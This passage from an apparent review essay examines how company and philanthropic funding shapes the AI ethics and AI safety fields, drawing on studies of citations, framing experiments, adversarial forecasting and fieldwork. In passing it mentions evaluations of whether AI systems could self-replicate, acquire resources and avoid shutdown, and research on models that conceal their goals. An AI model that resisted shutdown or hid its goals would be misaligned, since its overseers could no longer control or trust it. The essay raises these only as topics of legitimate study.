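Defenders of industry funding say it produces more research. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, who found that professors with industry funding published more. Hagendorff and Meding cite evidence that inventions from company-sponsored university research led to licences and patents more often than inventions from federally sponsored research. They also found that companies began publishing on two popular subjects, adversarial methods and reinforcement learning, about two years before universities did.

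Some of this advantage comes from selection. Hagendorff and Meding point out that established researchers with many publications and public grants are the most likely to attract company partners, and that companies hire successful academics. The higher citation counts would partly reflect which researchers companies choose to fund. Holman and Bruner use a model to explain how such a head start can grow even if everyone involved is honest.

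The argument from access is stronger. Ahmed and colleagues note that some faults, such as toxic language, may become visible only in very large models, which few universities can build. Even the Abdallas, who strongly criticize company money, concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open their systems. They would prefer a law that forces companies to do so. Until one exists, researchers may have to accept a conflict of interest to get data.

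Defenders also say that company-funded work gets used. IBM, for example, released a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness. But Ahmed and colleagues traced 32 million citations from American patents to research papers and found only 88 company papers on responsible AI among the cited works, compared with 7,532 company papers on other AI research. Patents cited 396 university papers on responsible AI and 15,236 on other AI research. Many practical uses don't appear in patents, including internal rules and decisions not to build something, so the low numbers are only moderate evidence against practical use. IBM, Microsoft and Google published the most on responsible AI and also cited it most in their patents, which gives the defence some support.

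These benefits do not show whether company funding helps ethics and safety researchers work together. A company could help a great deal by employing both groups in one building and giving them access to the same model, but none of these studies checked whether that leads to joint papers.

### Does the tobacco comparison hold?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* takes its name from Project Whitecoat, a tobacco-industry effort to recruit scientists. In 1954, after reports that smoking caused lung cancer, American tobacco companies advertised in over 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health experts. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

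Much of the research that tobacco companies funded was sound, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects. They rejected proposals that treated nicotine as addictive and looked for work that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. The companies then cited the list of grants in court as proof of their good character.

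The Abdallas see the same sequence in technology. Public trust fell in the late 2010s, and companies responded with ethics institutes, advisory councils and research grants. The Abdallas also cite a Reuters report on documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". They do not claim that technology companies intend to corrupt research, because they lack internal files like those that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release.

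The comparison with tobacco is a useful guide to what to look for. Tobacco companies showed that a funder can distort a field by paying for honest work on questions that do not threaten the funder's business. Such a strategy would produce the technical focus of company papers on responsible AI, but so would commercial interest. A firm that sells software to banks needs models whose decisions it can explain to a regulator, so it has a reason to study explainability even if it has no wish to deflect criticism.

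Three parts of the comparison fail or remain untested. The tobacco council selected projects to protect one product from one finding, whereas technology companies fund AI professors at the same rate whether or not they write about ethics. The Google documents show instructions to employees, whom a company can direct, and nobody has published similar instructions to university grantees. The evidence on tobacco and drug companies comes from fields where researchers can compare sponsored and independent studies of the same question. Young and colleagues cite reviews in which company sponsorship of drug trials was associated with results that favoured the company. AI ethics has few independent audits to compare with sponsored audits of the same system.

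The Abdallas acknowledge that technology companies differ from tobacco companies in several ways. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the harm from a recommendation algorithm is harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. They kept the analogy partly because early readers became defensive, and their gut reaction to tobacco made them take conflicts of interest seriously. Disgust at tobacco companies may make the analogy persuasive, but it isn't evidence about Google. The comparison is a much better argument for stricter disclosure and more research than for concluding that companies have captured AI ethics.

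### Silence, technical framing and confrontation

Company ties are associated with technical framing, at least among company employees. The claim that funded researchers avoid criticising companies is plausible, but it rests on testimony, a few leaked documents and contracts like the one with Pymetrics. None of these studies counted how often funded researchers criticise their funders.

If the technical framing does spread from employees to grantees, it should lead researchers in the two fields to ignore each other more than fight. An engineer who works on a fairness metric has little reason to read or attack people who worry about human extinction.

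Ethics researchers' silence about the companies that fund them could even reduce conflict with safety researchers. Many safety researchers work for the companies that ethics researchers criticise, so an ethics researcher who is less critical of Google will probably also be less critical of its safety team. The harshest attacks would then come from people without company money, including those who refused it out of distrust. Young and colleagues want FAccT to encourage open conflict with powerful companies. That is a different aim from conflict with safety researchers, but the two are hard to separate when the companies employ so many safety researchers.

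Comparing companies could test whether researchers avoid criticising their funders. The test would use audits and critical essays by researchers with money from either Google or Microsoft, but not both, and count how often each group criticises each company. For example, 40 papers with Google money might criticise Google 10 times and Microsoft 20 times, while 40 with Microsoft money show the reverse. General timidity or a technical education could not easily explain that pattern, because both would affect criticism of the two companies alike. Google's grantees may have better access to Google's systems and find more to criticise there, but that would increase criticism of their funder, so a clear shortage of it would be even more convincing.

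## Experiments on attention, disclosure and collaboration

No published experiment appears to have assigned funders to AI researchers at random. Random assignment would separate selection from influence, because chance would decide which funder supported each researcher. For example, two foundations could pool their applicants and draw lots to decide which foundation funds each one. But applicants would have to accept money from either, so the experiment would miss researchers who refuse one funder's money on principle, and they may well be among the most confrontational.

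The existing experiments, only some of which involve AI, each test a single step in the argument. They examine how readers react to talk of extinction, how readers judge research when they know who funded it, and what happens when researchers who wouldn't normally talk to each other have to.

### Does concern about extinction crowd out present harms?

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is not confined to ethics researchers. As *Big bang, low bar* recounts, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Critics usually make this argument in a sentence or two, but as a claim about money it needs four premises:

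1. Talk of extinction makes its audience more worried about extinction.
2. Attention is limited, so people who worry more about extinction worry less about present harms.
3. Governments and donors direct money towards whatever worries people most.
4. The money that goes to preventing extinction would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first two premises on the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the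 style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

Respondents then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or their impact if they happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. "Significant" means the result passed the usual 5% threshold after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

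| What respondents rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The results gave fairly good support to the first premise and much weaker support to the second. People who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The same headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in Study 1 they raised it. In Study 3, respondents in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

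The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is an exception, though its corrected p-value of 0.051 was just above the significance threshold. Study 3 was larger and found a small rise instead. The uncorrected p-value for that rise, 0.45, implies a margin of error of roughly 0.29 points, so Study 3 is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. But the two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the respondents in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each type instead of all of them. Either difference between the studies might explain the gap. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi describe their results better in the text, where they report no consistent evidence of distraction.

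*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* draws a much broader conclusion, treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, concludes more cautiously that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

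The cautious reading is better because people can become more worried about every risk, but a fixed grant budget can't give more money to every cause. Suppose a foundation officer divides $10 million in proportion to her concern. She rates present harms at 7 and extinction at 4, so work on present harms gets $6.4 million. After reading about extinction, she rates present harms at 8 and extinction at 7. Work on present harms now gets only $5.3 million, even though she is more worried about them than before. If her board also raises the budget to $15 million because of the new concern, that work gets $8 million. Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with both outcomes.

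Their respondents also don't award grants. Public concern may well affect government budgets through elections, but a small staff at Coefficient Giving decides on much of the private money for AI safety. These staff have already read a lot about extinction, so five more headlines would probably not change their minds. A closer test would give foundation and research council staff a fixed imaginary budget and vary what they read before they divide it.

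The fourth premise is also doubtful, because Coefficient funds causes other than AI, and the money it spends on AI safety might otherwise have gone to one of those rather than to AI ethics. The premise is more plausible for a research council with a fixed AI budget.

Campaigners may have less reason to compete over public attention than the distraction argument suggests. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. A safety group that used such messages would talk to the public about many of the same problems as an ethics group. That could make cooperation easier, but it could also make the two groups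 look more alike to donors.

### Do readers discount research because of who paid for it?

Funding could divide the fields even if it never changed what anyone wrote. If researchers trust a paper less when they learn who paid for it, they will be harder to convince with work funded by the other field's donors, however good that work is.

For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 503 specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented trials of three made-up drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. Each trial had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as its size and how many patients dropped out. Each summary listed the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or listed no funder. These combinations made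 27 different summaries (Petrie-Flom Center, *Clinical Research*, 2012).

The 269 doctors who took part were good at telling strong trials from weak ones. But they rated company-funded trials as less rigorous and had less confidence in the results, according to NEJM Clinician, and they trusted NIH-funded trials most. MM+M, a trade publication, reported that the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug when the summary disclosed company funding. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down company-funded studies by similar amounts whether the studies were strong or weak.

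Kesselheim and colleagues found this worrying because they thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder. An editorial in the same issue also criticised the doctors' suspicion. But it can be reasonable to discount even a rigorous study, because a summary of one well-designed trial can't show how many other trials the company ran and never published.

Other experiments found little or no effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug about equally reliable and relevant whether or not they saw that a company had paid for it. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. Kesselheim's participants knew that the drugs were invented and that the study was about funding, as NEJM's *Why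 I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out, so some may have answered as they thought a careful doctor should. Differences between countries or specialties could also explain the conflicting results.

The Dutch psychiatrists who received money or visits from drug companies found the trial more credible, while those with more scientific experience found it less credible. These are correlations, because the psychiatrists' company ties were not randomly assigned. But if AI researchers behave similarly, a safety researcher with a Coefficient grant would trust other Coefficient-funded work more than an ethics researcher would, even if both read the same paper and the same disclosure.

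Nobody seems to have published a similar test with AI research. AI researchers may plausibly also discount work paid for by funders they distrust, but it is hard to estimate by how much from the medical experiments. The doctors in those experiments read short summaries by strangers. AI researchers often already know the authors and their funders, so they may learn nothing new from a disclosure, and they can check some technical papers by rerunning the code. Both facts should make the effect smaller. But an ethics researcher who thinks safety donors have taken money and attention from her field has a personal reason to distrust them, and most doctors have no such reason to distrust a drug company.

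An inexpensive experiment could directly test whether a paper's funder affects trust and collaboration between the two fields. Researchers from both fields would read the same abstract, with the funder randomly listed as Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, a research council or nobody. They would then say how much they trusted the paper and whether they would cite it or work with its authors. If researchers discounted the paper only when it named one of the other field's funders, money would be a barrier to joint work even where the research was sound.

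### Putting scientists in the same room

Some researchers fail to work together because they haven't met. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady and colleagues tested how much one meeting affects whether researchers collaborate. They worked with Harvard Medical School, which was offering up to $800,000, mainly in grants of $50,000, for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Every application needed at least two investigators, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012.

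The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to twelve rooms, four on each night. For 45 minutes, half the people in a room stood beside posters of their research ideas while the other half walked around and talked to them. Then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms missed only the chance to talk to each other during the session.

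Pairs from the same room applied together 0.28% of the time, 75% more often than pairs from different rooms (0.16%). This is about a third of the effect of working in the same hospital, which is large for one evening. But the evidence is somewhat fragile, because the result is significant at the 5% level in some versions of the analysis and only at the 10% level in others. The increase also amounts to only about eight extra pairs of co-applicants, out of roughly 6,500 pairs in twelve rooms of about 34 people.

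The experiment supports the idea that researchers who want a partner can miss a suitable one nearby, but it is much weaker evidence about ethics and safety researchers. The Harvard participants all wanted the same grant and needed a partner to apply for it, and most had no reason to regard the others' work as harmful. The effect was also strongest for pairs in the same clinical area, who probably had the least to explain to each other. A sociologist who interviews welfare claimants and an engineer who studies the inside of a model have much more to explain, so one evening together would probably have less effect on whether they collaborate.

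The experiment also can't show whether money for joint work creates collaboration, because people in all twelve rooms could apply for the same grants. Boudreau and colleagues varied only who met, and their count of applications does not separate nominal joint projects from real ones.

### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events, tried a more demanding form of contact between people who already disagreed about AI, called adversarial collaboration. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one such project, on whether AI will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100.

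They had tried persuasion before, in a 2022 tournament that gave specialists and generalist forecasters incentives to share their best arguments about threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged with each other enough, so the new project, in April and May 2023, was smaller and more intensive.

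The project had eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the dispute.

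| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the deaths of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI is better than people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low wellbeing within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
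| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap on the main question shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Even this may overstate the effect of the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. No comparison group made forecasts without talking to the other side, so nobody can tell how much the gap would have shrunk anyway.

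Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, because members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also did not find a near-term event that would resolve much of it. One of the best of their roughly 250 ideas was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average.

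The groups agreed much more about the long run. Both thought very powerful AI was likely this century and saw a substantial chance that it would eventually do terrible damage. Many sceptics found their own forecasts alarming, and one called a 1% risk high. Another participant thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance. People who disagree greatly about a probability can therefore still agree that a problem needs work, and perhaps agree on what work to do.

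Each group also thought it would be very informative to know whether its own peers later changed their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people learn from others whose judgment they trust. If so, funders could affect beliefs without pressuring anyone, because a foundation that funds most of a researcher's colleagues helps determine whose changes of mind that researcher notices.

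Convergence may also be too strict a test. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) draws on surveys or interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects, most of them in the social sciences. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories but often came to understand the problem better, and they described most conflicts as minor. These results are probably too favorable, because everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. (Tetlock also worked on the AI project.) Still, critical bridging requires people to state their disagreements openly, not resolve them, and the AI project did quite well by that standard.

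It is unclear how well this would work between ethics and safety researchers. The sceptics were mostly forecasters, and both groups could state their views on the project's question as a probability. Ethics and safety researchers also disagree about whose harm should come first, what counts as evidence and who should decide. An ethics researcher could accept the concerned group's 20% forecast and still object that a few wealthy donors choose how to respond to it.

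Open Philanthropy, the largest safety funder, paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the reading for the sceptics. The funder was willing to pay for serious argument with sceptics, but it also had some say in who represented one side. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for collaborative people in both groups, but moderators still had to step in a few times when the discussion became combative. Researchers who publicly attack the other field would probably be harder to recruit and need more moderation.

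## Fieldwork and programme documents on how funders shape a community's identity

Participants spent at most eight weeks in these experiments, whereas a research community forms over years, as its members read the same books, learn from the same mentors and apply for the same grants. Ethnographers and historians have studied how this happened in AI safety, and funders' documents show what work they invited. This evidence can show how money reached a community and what people did with it. But nobody can observe the same community with different funders, so the evidence is much weaker on what the money changed.

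### How people join the safety community

The main fieldwork is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from her time at Princeton. (She is not the Ahmed whose team compared company and university papers.) They studied how people in AI safety come to share values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed says in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they started in 2022 with the Future Fund, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, and 80,000 Hours, a career advice site with close ties to effective altruism. They also observed web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

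A talk notice from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, lists the four sites where Ahmed and her colleagues think the community sustains itself. Donors have funded activity at all four.

| Site | What people do there | Examples of donor money |
|---|---|---|
| Forums and career advice | Discuss AI risk on LessWrong and find jobs through 80,000 Hours | Open Philanthropy has supported both |
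| Forecasting | Estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be | Open Philanthropy has funded the Forecasting Research Institute |
| Research | Post papers online, often without peer review, and train new researchers | The Future Fund paid for some professors' release from teaching |
| Prizes | Compete to answer a donor's question | The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy both announced contests |

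A newcomer can therefore read about AI risk, get career advice, train and find a job without meeting an ethics researcher. This can happen without any of these donors forbidding contact between the fields.

Members also maintain the culture themselves. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and how votes from established users count for more. Users decide which posts other people see, even if a donor pays for the servers and staff, so an ethics researcher who posts a critical essay there has to persuade people who already like the site.

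Ahmed told Overthink that most of her interviewees were very earnest, and she did not find that people had taken up these ideas for money. She said that some people wore effective altruist merchandise while saying that they only liked the community. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that computer science professors with Future Fund money for a semester away from teaching saw it as just another grant. Such a professor may not feel part of the safety community, but if she spends the semester on safety research, the field still gains papers and perhaps students.

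Far more people now want to train as safety researchers than programmes can take. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. With so many applicants, a training programme can shape the field just by choosing whom to admit.

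Ahmed and her colleagues' interpretation warrants more caution than their description of the sites. They began with a donor's grants, so money was likely to look central. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, whose editors had the contributors review each other's work. In the same issue, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres fiercely attack the ideas behind AI safety. Reviewers from the safety community might have asked harder questions about whether its members think alike.

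*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Interviews by a more sympathetic researcher for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) give a more mixed picture. All the participants accepted to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but many criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations. People in AI safety may agree that the problem matters and still disagree strongly about what to do.

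### Contests for people who disagree with the funder

The two largest effective altruist donors of 2022 both offered to pay people to challenge their views, which suggests they wanted more than agreement. The Future Fund announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about the future of AI. After Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, Beckstead told entrants in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid and suggested they enter Open Philanthropy's contest instead.

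That contest drew 135 entries in 2023. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its report on the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which generalist forecasters were much less worried about AI than specialists. Open Philanthropy said the award reflected its interest in challenges to the worldview behind its grants.

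The contest was about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Someone who thought the risk was 1% rather than 10% could enter, but an objection to the donors' power was mostly off topic because it wouldn't change either estimate. Open Philanthropy was paying for serious disagreement, but mostly among people who already accepted its questions.

### The reward for neglected problems

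A common rule for choosing grants may do more than any contest to keep the fields apart. 80,000 Hours recommends problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Ahmed summarises the site's early case for safety as the claim that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. The argument for entering safety therefore included a comparison with ethics.

Campos and Schiff describe a related habit among safety donors, who try to estimate what would have happened without a grant. If ten teams are already working on a question, they reason, an eleventh adds little, because one of the others would probably find the answer anyway.

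Suppose a researcher wants to study why a medical chatbot gives some patients worse advice and conceals its uncertainty. She could call this fairness research or research on deceptive models. If the foundation counts 1,000 people in the first field and 50 in the second, she would add 0.1% to the workforce under the first label and 2% under the second. The same work would look twenty times as neglected under the second label, which gives her a good reason to leave fairness out of her application.

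This is brand differentiation, a side effect of the sensible rule that a donor with limited money should avoid paying for work that others will do anyway. The rule rewards researchers for distinguishing themselves from other fields, which they can do without hostility. Its effect should weaken as the safety field grows. Ahmed points out that safety is no longer neglected, so a foundation that applied the rule strictly might now prefer a joint project that few people in either field have tried.

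### Allies in companies but not in ethics

In Campos and Schiff's history, the ideas came before the large donations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of a machine more capable than people. In 2005 it turned to the danger that such a machine might pose. MIRI and the philosophers around Nick Bostrom treated this danger as a technical problem long before Open Philanthropy started its AI programme in 2016. By 2023 that programme had granted $330 million.

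AI safety research also had early ties to AI companies. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. In 2015 Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI.

Money probably had a clearer effect on the balance within AI safety. Around 2015, a group that included Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky became more influential than the people around MIRI. Karnofsky's group expected AI to improve more gradually, considered the safety problem less intractable, favoured experiments on existing systems and was more willing to work with companies. Campos and Schiff argue that Open Philanthropy's grants then let it express its own strategic preferences across the field. Because Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy and shared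 the views its money helped to spread, this looks much more like selection than influence.

Campos and Schiff find it paradoxical that the safety community formed a coalition with AI companies but largely failed to form one with ethics researchers, whose goals are arguably closer to its own. In 2023, for example, the chief executives of the leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

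Social ties explain some of this paradox. Safety researchers already had friends and former colleagues at the companies, and they needed access to the companies' models. Ethics researchers could not offer that access. Many also criticised the companies, so allying with them could have strained those friendships. Campos and Schiff worry that ties with industry may stop safety donors from funding work that is too hostile to company leaders. That would be an influence effect, but they don't identify any grant refused for this reason.

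They also say that competition for attention and funding created resentment between the fields, but their two examples are mostly about solidarity and whose harm comes first. In the first, ethics researchers criticised Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, because he had not spoken up when Google forced out Gebru. In the second, Gebru and others attacked the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development, because of its emphasis on extinction. Neither example shows that anyone started the dispute to attract a donor.

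### Fieldwork on AI ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that similar fieldwork on AI ethics is largely lacking. The nearest studies are of ethics staff inside companies rather than the research community. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at technology firms and found that they had to fit their work to their industry's faith in technical solutions, talent and markets. The workers Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) faced similar constraints. They struggled to get attention for ethics when the company's priority was launching products, and their results were hard to express in the metrics managers rewarded.

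These effects come from an employer's influence, and they would push ethics staff towards technical and measurable work. They provide little evidence of how a foundation grant would affect a sociologist at a university.

Metcalf and Jenna Burrell edited the special issue that included Ahmed's paper, collecting papers that had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often discouraged the authors from naming power, or had found the papers too negative about the research community. He thinks even interdisciplinary computing venues limit how critical an author can be. The pressure he describes came from peer reviewers, not funders, and an editor who gathers rejected papers will hear mainly from people with complaints. Some of the papers may also have deserved rejection.

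Critics of AI safety have studied how its members recruit and fund each other, while most studies of AI ethics come from people who sympathise with it. Nobody seems to have followed doctoral students as they join the FAccT community, for example, to see which foundations pay for their fellowships, what they learn to say about safety and who gets the jobs. Without such research, a finding that AI safety has a monoculture cannot show that it is more closed than AI ethics.

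### What researchers say about their incentives

Bo and colleagues interviewed and surveyed people from both fields, so their findings are a useful check on these separate accounts. They studied research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments, rather than funders. Their work is still relevant here because the choice of methods divides the fields, and funding affects that choice.

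Respondents rated how much various barriers had kept them from such research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, compared with 1.7 for lack of collaborators and about 1 for effects on publication or career. Disciplines did not differ significantly in their ratings for time, funding or access to participants, so ethics-minded researchers in this sample did not report being much shorter of money than technical ones. The survey probably missed people who had left the field for lack of money.

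The disciplines also largely agreed on the severity of four risks, including human extinction and biased decisions. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area. Both results suggest that the fields have less to disagree about than their public arguments imply, though people who attend a joint conference are the most likely to hold that view.

The two groups differed more over methods. The model that Bo and colleagues fitted implies that, for a serious, current risk, sociotechnical researchers rated studies with people 0.74 points more useful than other methods, and technical researchers rated them 0.42 points more useful (0.74 − 0.32). For a milder, future risk, sociotechnical researchers had almost no preference (0.03), while technical researchers slightly preferred other methods (by 0.29). Technical researchers do value studies with people, but they lose interest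 sooner when the risk is distant. This may well be a sincere judgement, since a system that doesn't exist yet has no users to interview.

Supervisors can enforce such preferences without a funder's involvement. One doctoral student interviewed by Bo and colleagues said their adviser cared only about better benchmark scores and very capable AI. The student planned to include the topics they thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee had mentors who opposed work with human subjects. Students in these labs might not apply to a joint programme even if a foundation opened one.

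Bo and colleagues found most of their participants at a conference that one governance researcher thought still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another interviewee said its attempts to bridge ethics and safety "didn't quite work this year". A shared venue can therefore still reflect unequal funding, though two comments are not enough to show how much.

### What funders ask for

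Bo and colleagues argue that calls for proposals discourage some researchers before they write anything. If a call lists only technical topics, people who do interviews or fieldwork infer that the funder doesn't value their methods. Bo and colleagues cite OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute as examples. But one of their interviewees, who reviews grant applications, had seen promising movement towards sociotechnical research.

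Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) listed 21 research areas in its 2025 call for technical safety research, including adversarial tests of models and ways to understand their internal workings. An ethics researcher with the right technical skills could have applied, but most people who publish at FAccT would have found little in the call for them.

Humanity AI's programme has almost the reverse problem. Its five focus areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. A sociologist who studies how AI changes teaching would easily recognise her work under education, while an engineer who studies whether models conceal their goals might find a place under security. But "security" could just as easily mean protecting personal data as protecting people from dangerous models.

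The topics on the two funders' lists overlap so little that most researchers would read one list and ignore the other. Neither list criticises the other field, so this would encourage disengagement, as in the earlier example of separate funders, rather than confrontation.

Staff statements also suggest what safety donors value. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples include company safety policies, export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes. He considers public argument a small part of the work, though perhaps a necessary one. An applicant who took this as guidance would have no reason to start a public quarrel with ethics researchers, but would find no mention of working with them either.

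lukeprog was writing because he kept meeting misconceptions about what his team funds and why, even among effective altruists. Applicants can act only on what they believe a funder wants. If they wrongly believe that Coefficient dislikes joint work with ethics researchers, they may drop it from their plans, and Coefficient's staff will never see the proposals they could have funded. A short public statement that such work is welcome would be a cheap way to find out whether this is happening.

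### One agency, three sets of partners

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has run three relevant programmes with outside money. Together they are the closest thing to a comparison of funders within one institution.

| Programme | Year of first call | Partners | Research it invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in Artificial Intelligence | 2019 | Amazon | Computational work on bias, transparency, accountability and related topics |
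| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Ways to keep systems safe in unexpected conditions, including inspection of a model's internal logic |
| Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies | 2024 | Ford Foundation and four other philanthropic funders | Work by teams from several disciplines and sectors on the responsible use of technology |

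The topics match the partners closely. Open Philanthropy helped pay for safety, while Ford, a longtime funder of social justice work, helped pay for responsible design. A researcher who looked only at the names would see the divide between ethics and safety repeated inside a single agency.

The NSF's programmes with Amazon and Open Philanthropy both mainly suited computer scientists, although the first concerned fairness and the second safety. Its programme with Ford required broader teams. The three programmes therefore separate technical from social research at least as clearly as they separate safety from ethics. The NSF's internal structure could explain this, because its computing directorate ran the first two programmes and its newer technology directorate ran the third.

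The calls also do not show whether the NSF chose the topics because of its partners. The NSF may have wanted a safety programme and then looked for a donor to share the cost, or a donor may have proposed it. The topics may also reflect their dates, since fairness was a prominent subject in 2019 and interest in AI safety had risen sharply by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The NSF did not let Amazon help choose the winners, so Amazon could have had influence only through the subject of the call or through researchers' guesses about what a company would like.

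The division still has a drawback because it can separate research on the same problem. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model fails on patients who differ from those in its training data. In 2019 a researcher could have proposed to study this as unfairness to a minority, and in 2023 as a failure under unexpected conditions. The two proposals would have gone to different reviewers and probably cited different papers.

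Public award records could show how much the programmes kept researchers apart. If many investigators won grants from both the fairness and the safety programme, the two groups were less separate than the programme titles suggest. If almost none did, one would then need to check whether they had worked in both fields before 2019. No one appears to have published this comparison.

### When governments change the label

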